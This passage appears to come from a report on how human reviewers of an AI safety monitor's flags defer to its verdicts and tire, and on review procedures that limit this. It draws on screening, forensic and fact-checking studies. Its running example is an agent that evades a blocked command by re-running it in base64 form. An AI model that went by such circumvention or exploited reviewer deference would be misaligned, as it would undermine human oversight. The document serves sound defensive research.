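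Let *a* be the reviewer's own sensitivity. Under the reviewer model, the share of known violations that the reviewer labels correctly is

d + (1 − d)a when the monitor appears to have flagged them

(1 − d)a when the monitor appears to have cleared them

The difference between the two rates is *d*. Dividing the lower rate by 1 − *d* gives *a*. If a reviewer labels 95 percent of the flagged violations and 45 percent of the cleared ones correctly,

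d = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50

a = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90

This reviewer has good judgment but copies half of the AI's verdicts. A reviewer who never defers but recognizes only 45 percent of violations would do just as badly on the violations the AI cleared, but would also score 45 percent on those it flagged. Hiding the verdicts would help the first reviewer, while the second needs training or clearer rules.

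The software should randomly choose which verdict each reviewer sees on a given case. If the team used only the monitor's real misses as its "cleared" violations, those violations would probably be subtler than the flagged ones, and reviewers' errors on these harder cases would look like deference.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers defer equally to flags and clearances. The reviewer described earlier judges every flag independently but copies 90 percent of clearances. If their own sensitivity is 90 percent, they would label 90 percent of flagged violations correctly but only 9 percent of cleared ones. The formulas would give a *d* of 0.81 and an *a* of 0.47, so the team would wrongly conclude that this reviewer had poor judgment.

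Showing reviewers some known violations without a verdict solves this, because their score on those cases estimates *a* directly. The team can then calculate deference to clearances separately, using the formula from the relabeling audit. If the true deference rate is 0.5, the team needs about 130 known violations with a "cleared" verdict and 130 with no verdict to estimate it to within 0.1. The relabeling audit needed about 8,200 ordinary cleared cases in each group.

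Known harmless cases measure deference to flags better than known violations do. A reviewer who recognizes 90 percent of violations without a flag can improve by at most 10 points when they see one. False flags on harmless cases can change the reviewer's labels much more. In the earlier example, they raised the fresh reviewer's false-alarm rate from 2 to 51 percent.

### Detection by queue position

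Inserted cases appear at random positions, so the early and late ones should be about equally hard. A team can plot the share that reviewers label correctly against the number of cases or hours since their last break, and look for a decline.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, tested 1,482 screeners with 642,035 fictional threats projected into X-ray images of bags. The screeners usually worked for about 20 minutes at a time. Detection fell slightly over a session, and more steeply when screeners had more bags to check per minute. Both effects were small compared with the differences between individual screeners.

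Longer sessions gave a similar result. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, did the same for the airport study described earlier, in which 22 of the screeners could work for up to an hour. Detection fell only at high image rates, though the freedom to stop when tired may have limited the decline. The paper also cites an earlier study in which detection at high image rates fell from 94 to 87 percent over 30 minutes.

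Neither airport recorded false alarms, so the researchers could not be certain whether screeners became worse at recognizing threats or less willing to report them. In the study of longer sessions, screeners sent fewer bags for hand searches as time passed, which is consistent with a stricter criterion, meaning less willingness to report. A team that also inserts harmless cases can calculate d′ and the criterion for different parts of a session.

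Varying the verdict helps here as well, because tired reviewers may copy more instead of simply seeing less. The table uses invented rates.

| Part of session | Flagged violations labeled correctly | Cleared violations labeled correctly | Estimated d | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| End, if mainly deference grows | 94% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| End, if only judgment declines | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

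If the team showed only correct flags, it would see a drop from 95 to 94 percent in the middle row and think that reviewers hardly tired.

A team needs about 200 inserted violations in each third of the day to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 90 percent in the first third to 80 percent in the last. If each reviewer labels 90 cases a day and three are inserted violations, each third contains one on average, so ten reviewers would need 20 working days. The team should also compare early and late results for the same people, because reviewers who get furthest through the queue may be the ones who read least carefully.

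### How little a clean record proves

A reviewer who catches all 30 inserted violations may still miss many real ones. Someone who misses 10 percent of violations has a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. The highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible after *n* catches and no misses, at 95 percent confidence, comes from

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately m = 3/n

If reviewers miss none of 30 inserted cases, that rules out only a miss rate above about 10 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without a miss. By the same calculation, Houston's 901 satisfactory results rule out an overall rate of unsatisfactory results above about 0.3 percent, but the 25 firearms cases among them rule out only a rate above 11 percent.

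The formula treats each case as a separate test. If the 30 violations are variations on five attacks, a reviewer who recognizes those five will catch all 30, and the result is little evidence of whether the reviewer would catch a sixth attack.

Ranking reviewers takes even more cases than estimating how the whole group performs. At the European airport, a screener needed about 100 projections for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If *k* is the new number of cases divided by the old one, the reliability changes from *r* to

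kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With 30 cases instead of 100, *k* is 0.3 and reliability drops to about 0.41, so chance would account for more than half of the variation in scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if scores have consequences for individuals. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 projections per screener in half a year, far more than most monitoring teams could insert.

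### How insertion changes the work

Adding violations to a queue makes them less rare, so people miss fewer of them. Airports use projected threats partly for this reason. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* reports that changing how often threats appeared in a simulation shifted screeners' criterion for reporting them.

The effect could be large where real violations are very rare. The ideal reviewer from the discussion of rare violations has a d′ of 2.5 and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If inserted cases raised the share of violations from 0.1 to 3 percent, this reviewer's misses would fall from 48 to 8 percent of violations, but false alarms would rise from 0.7 to 14 percent of harmless cases. Real reviewers probably adjust much less.

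Even a smaller shift would affect the calibration set, which excludes the inserted cases but includes the ordinary cases that reviewers label alongside them. If reviewers wrongly labeled more of those ordinary cases as violations, the monitor would seem to miss more violations than it does.

If the team inserts cases at a steady rate throughout label collection, the results at least reflect the conditions in which reviewers produced the labels. A one-week audit might measure reviewers when they are unusually alert and provide little information about the previous months. Anthropic's study largely avoided this problem by planting only one dangerous command per tester, but a single command provides almost no information about an individual tester.

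### Telling reviewers about false verdicts

Showing staff false verdicts is a form of deception, even for a good purpose. The team should tell reviewers beforehand that the queue will contain tests, that some will show a wrong verdict, and how it will use the results. It doesn't have to say which cases are tests. Airport screeners know that projections measure their performance, and Houston's analysts know that disguised cases exist.

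This warning may reduce deference. In the worked example, adding 100 known violations, each with a false clearance, raises the share of violations among cleared transcripts from 1.6 to 2.7 percent, which gives reviewers a good reason to trust clearances less. The team would then measure less deference than reviewers showed before the program began.

Afterwards, reviewers need to learn which verdicts were false and what the right answers were. Otherwise, someone who accepted a false clearance might conclude that the rule permits that behavior and apply the same reasoning to real cases. Once reviewers know the answers, the team has to retire those cases, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff.

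False verdicts should never appear on live cases, because a reviewer who believes one might let a real attack continue. Someone outside the review team also has to know which cases are tests, in case a reviewer reports one as an emergency. Similarly, when Houston submits a test in a police officer's name, it tells the officer in case an analyst calls with questions.

Reviewers may come to accept such tests. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) surveyed 338 fingerprint examiners and found that those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favorably than the others did. But laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to adopt the tests. Reviewers might object more to false verdicts than to disguised cases, because false verdicts come from a tool that their employer otherwise asks them to trust.

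## Review procedures that limit deference and fatigue

An audit can show that reviewers copy the monitor's verdicts or miss more violations late in a session. To prevent this, a team has to change when reviewers see the verdict, how much of the monitor's output they see, or how many cases they judge.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The simplest change is to have reviewers record a label before they see the AI's verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order in two experiments with simulated criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence, and also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. One group saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first, then saw the assessment and confirmed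 or changed it.

In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each rated the probability of guilt in three cases as high, medium or low. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct, AI not on screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision correct, AI on screen | 43% | 34% |
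| Accepted the AI's assessment | 14% | 20% |

People who judged first did much better than the other group until they saw the AI's wrong assessment. The number who were right then fell from 49 to 32, and chance could explain their remaining lead. Only ten accepted the AI's answer. The 32 who gave neither the right answer nor the AI's must have chosen "medium", halfway between the AI's answer and the one the evidence supported. A team that counted only accepted verdicts would miss most of this influence, and reviewers who can mark a transcript "unclear" might use that option in the same way.

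Seeing the AI's verdict first helped when the verdict was right. Of the participants who saw it first, 63 percent judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who made their own judgment first.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI assessment. Participants now gave their own judgment of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong, those who judged before seeing its assessment gave an average rating of 18 if the statements pointed to innocence and 80 if they pointed to guilt. Those who had already seen the assessment averaged 28 and 71. When the AI was right, the groups did not differ significantly. But with the wrong assessments on screen, only 31 percent of those who judged first and 30 percent of the others decided all three cases correctly.

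Agudo and colleagues conclude that a wrong AI assessment can spoil a good first judgment. Their first experiment supports this directly. The second is harder to interpret because people gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but chose among the three options when they had the AI's help. The researchers also cite two earlier experiments in which people who judged first did make better final decisions, so whether judging first improves final decisions remains uncertain.

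The reviewer's first judgment is enough for calibration if the software saves it separately from the final label. In the worked example of 10,000 transcripts, if reviewers switched to the monitor's verdict in half of their disagreements with it, the monitor's estimated precision would be 70 percent based on their final labels and 39 percent based on their first labels, compared with a true precision of 42 percent.

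Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice for people who oversee agents, and note that it leaves a record for later analysis. With both labels recorded, a team can count how often each reviewer changes a label toward the monitor's verdict, without hiding verdicts from anyone. Some of those changes will be sensible corrections, so the count alone can't show that a reviewer defers too much.

### Sequential unmasking

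Forensic scientists have developed a more detailed version of the same idea, because they often compare an ambiguous trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

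*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime-scene sample and write down their interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. An analyst who knows which features to expect may find them in an unclear sample. The FBI made this kind of error when it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because an official investigation found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake.

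*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) sets out a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. It also limits how far examiners may change their first analysis after they see the suspect's sample, and they document any changes (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds of evidence. Examiners start with the evidence itself, then receive other information in sequence, with priority given to the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

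In the base64 case, a reviewer would first read the transcript, decode the command and note what it did. They would then check the server logs and record a label. The software would reveal the monitor's score only after the reviewer had recorded the label, and would then show the monitor's written argument. If the reviewer changed the label, the software would save the new label and the reason for the change alongside the original.

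The fingerprint result shows why examiners might need such a procedure, but not how well it works. In *Authors' Response*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2009) agreed that researchers still had to establish how much such effects influence DNA analysis, but thought it foolish to assume in the meantime that the effects were harmless.

Telling people to concentrate on the evidence may not be enough. In an experiment with 293 participants, *What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested instructions to focus on the evidence instead of a suspect, to look for facts that would disprove one's belief, or to do both. None of the instructions helped people judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. The researchers suggest the instructions may have been too brief. Software that hides the AI's verdict doesn't rely on reviewers to ignore it.

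### Showing evidence without a verdict

A team can also show reviewers some of the AI's work but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers scored those judgments against the majority view of three specially trained fact-checkers.

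An AI system checked the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for single raters and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among raters.

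People did better where the AI was unsure. Its confidence was 62 percent or lower on 280 sentences, and it was right about 60.5 percent of these, while the majority vote was right about 71.3 percent. Using the human labels for those 280 sentences gave about 30 more correct answers and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. (The researchers chose the cutoff on the same sentences, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.)

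They then compared ten groups of raters. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different version of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for the main versions. "No clear change" means chance could explain the difference from working alone.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
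| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Opposing arguments from the AI | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

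The paper doesn't state the 45 percent, but its other averages imply it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The formulas from the relabeling audit imply that they adopted the verdict about half the time when it was right and about a quarter of the time when it was wrong. So they used some judgment about when to follow the AI, but still adopted enough wrong verdicts to make them much less accurate when it was wrong.

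Selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have remained useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. But this was one significant result among nine comparisons with unassisted raters. Even if none of the nine forms helped, nine independent tests would have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The quotations were also not clearly better than most other forms of help.

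A follow-up study collected enough ratings from people who saw quotations to take majority votes. These votes were correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences and brought the combined system to 91.3 percent accuracy. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the gain over 89.3 percent.

A later round supports that explanation. Single raters working alone correctly judged 74.1 percent of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3 percent. They were now as accurate as the earlier group that saw quotations. Combining the AI with majority votes gave 90.3 percent accuracy when raters worked alone and 90.5 percent when they saw quotations. Raters who have learned to find and judge sources probably gain less from an AI that does it for them. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0 percent. The AI was still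 right on only 60.5 percent of those sentences, so following it hurt accuracy more now that the raters were better.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their answers were right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

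A monitor could similarly show reviewers the relevant commands, decoded and with their results, but no score or argument. The comparison isn't exact, because a web quotation can support either answer, while highlighting a command suggests something is wrong with it. The team could reduce this problem by highlighting a few commands in every transcript, including those the monitor cleared. But a monitor can't highlight a violation it missed, and its highlights may draw the reviewer's attention away from that violation. Labels from highlighted transcripts are therefore not fully blind.

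### Shorter sessions and fewer cases

Hiding the AI's verdict doesn't help when a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and splitting long-running oversight into shifts for several people. They base these ideas on earlier research but don't test them on people who oversee AI agents.

The workplace studies described earlier give only weak support for a strict limit on session length, because detection mostly didn't decline during a session unless airport images came quickly. Limiting pace may therefore matter more than limiting hours. A ten-minute break every hour would use a sixth of reviewers' time, so a team should test whether it helps, for example by randomly assigning session lengths and comparing results on inserted cases.

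Reviewers could rotate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This would help them stay in practice and would also produce blind labels. But violations would be just as rare, and reviewers who move between codebases would have to relearn the context.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviewers who speed up while their approval rate stays the same. But speed alone is a poor warning sign, since the English radiologists' time per case fell by a quarter without any loss in the cancers they found. A missed inserted case is a more direct sign. One miss is weak evidence of a person's ability, but it may be reason enough to suggest a break.

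The DeepMind study tested sending fewer cases to people. Raters had to check only the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the AI was less confident, and overall accuracy rose. This works well for daily decisions but leaves errors out of a calibration set. The AI made about 111 errors on those 280 sentences and about 125 on the other 1,638, so a team that labeled only the uncertain cases would miss more than half of the AI's errors.

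Removing almost certainly harmless cases can also make violations less rare among those that remain. Suppose the monitor's scores in the worked example follow two normal curves of equal width. If the team dropped the lowest-scoring 52 percent of transcripts from a full review, it would lose about 10 of the 500 violations, and the share of violations among the rest would rise from 5 to 10 percent. The team would still have to check a random sample of the dropped transcripts to estimate how many violations it had lost.

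For agents that ask permission, Mitchell and colleagues suggest allowing routine actions without a request, using software for checks that need no judgment, and grouping related actions into one review. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer also supports making fewer requests, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve that produces this result.

Reviewing actions in groups gives people fewer decisions to make and more context for each. But the agent may have done damage before anyone looks, and a single label for the group doesn't identify the action that broke the rule. Reviewers could approve a plan instead, but someone who approves a harmless plan may never notice that the agent departed from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

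### The case against unaided labeling

Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that having people grade without AI help avoids their tendency to approve an AI's verdicts but creates other problems. When the answers are long and complex, graders have to compress many considerations into one score, and they get tired, apply inconsistent standards and overlook details.

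Only 25 of the 150 participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment accepted the AI's wrong assessment, although Dietz cites the study as evidence that people blindly agree with an AI they are asked to check. Many of the others rejected the assessment but still failed to reach the right answer, which is just as bad for the labels.

The criticism of unaided labeling has some support. *WhoSaidIt*, by researchers at Duolingo, compared original human labels with revised ones. The original labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but the annotators had often missed about half of the cases where an attribute was present. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers favored texts on which a model and the annotators disagreed, and they had also refined the definitions. Still, if a blind reviewer in the worked example recognized only half of violations,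 the monitor's measured precision would be 22 percent instead of 42.

People's standards can also change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build automatic tests for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but grading also changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift.

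Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, then wanted to require it only of most items after seeing how often the model broke the rule. One of these two also marked some answers as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said about a rule on hashtags.

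The study was small, and participants were setting their own standards instead of applying a company's rule. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading a model's answers. It raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to the particular answers people saw.

A reviewer might start by counting every encoded command after a blocked one as circumvention, but after twenty harmless examples, count only those meant to get around the filter. The early and late labels would then follow different rules. In a plot of labels by queue position, this change could look exactly like fatigue, but a break wouldn't fix it. Reviewers might also loosen a rule because agents break it so often.

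A team can let reviewers revise the labeling rule on a pilot set, then freeze the wording and label a fresh sample. If the rule changes again, the team has to relabel the earlier cases. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for teams that use language models as judges, asks whether they changed their criteria after tuning the judge. If they did, they may have unconsciously moved the standard toward the judge's answers.

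### People choose the criteria, the model finds the matches

Dietz proposes instead that people decide what matters and a model look for it. In a prototype tool, an expert reads anonymized answers in random order, then highlights passages or writes notes about information that a good answer should contain. In one example, a language model turns the note "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity" into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert can edit the question.

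The expert also marks each item, called a nugget, as something an answer must have, should have or must avoid. The expert can see which passages the model would match to a nugget before accepting its wording. The model then checks every answer for every nugget and records the supporting text.

In the base64 case, reviewers might be asked whether a filter blocked a command, whether the agent then ran the same command in another form, and whether the engineer had allowed it to. Each question is easier to answer than "Did the agent circumvent a control?", and with separate answers a later reviewer can see where two people disagree.

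Dietz reports no trial with users, so the tool's effect on accuracy is unknown. A more basic problem for calibration is that the answers still depend on AI, even though humans control the questions. If the matching model doesn't decode the base64 command, it will find no circumvention, and a similar monitor may well make the same mistake. The preview could also let the model influence the questions, if experts reword them until its matches look right.

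A calibration team could have people answer the same questions without seeing the monitor's output. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) also recommends breaking complex labels into smaller steps with explicit reasoning. Reviewers can still use tools that save effort without suggesting a label, such as a program that decodes base64, searches the transcript or retrieves a server log.

### Calibration sets and daily review

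A team can use different procedures for labeling a calibration set and for daily review, because the calibration set has to reveal the monitor's mistakes, while daily review has to produce good decisions quickly.

Suppose a team draws 300 flagged and 1,000 cleared transcripts from the worked example, and reviewers spend five minutes on each. One blind label per transcript would take about 108 hours, and the set would contain only about 16 violations that the monitor missed. That is too much work to repeat every day, but reasonable when the company changes its monitor or its agents. A second blind label for every transcript would double the time, so the team might add one only for a random subset.

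Daily review covers the 825 flags and would take about 69 hours. Having reviewers record a first label before they see the verdict would add about 14 hours if it took an extra minute per case. Reviewers would still know that the monitor had flagged every case in the queue, so these first labels would be less independent than those from the shuffled calibration set.

Whether daily reviewers should also see the monitor's argument depends on how often the monitor is right. In the DeepMind study, showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. If monitors had the same effects, showing reviewers the reasoning and verdict would help only when more than about 53 percent of verdicts were right. In the worked example, 42 percent of flags are right, so reviewers' accuracy on flagged transcripts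 would fall by about 3 points. On cleared transcripts, 98 percent of verdicts are right, so accuracy would rise, but reviewers would accept more of the monitor's misses.

Some alarms require action before a reviewer can make a careful first judgment. If pausing the agent would be too disruptive or wouldn't stop the harm, the reviewer should immediately see all the information, including the AI's verdict, and the software should mark the resulting label as assisted. For less urgent cases, Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person or committee outside the process settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. That could improve daily decisions, but settling only the disagreements would still bias a calibration set.
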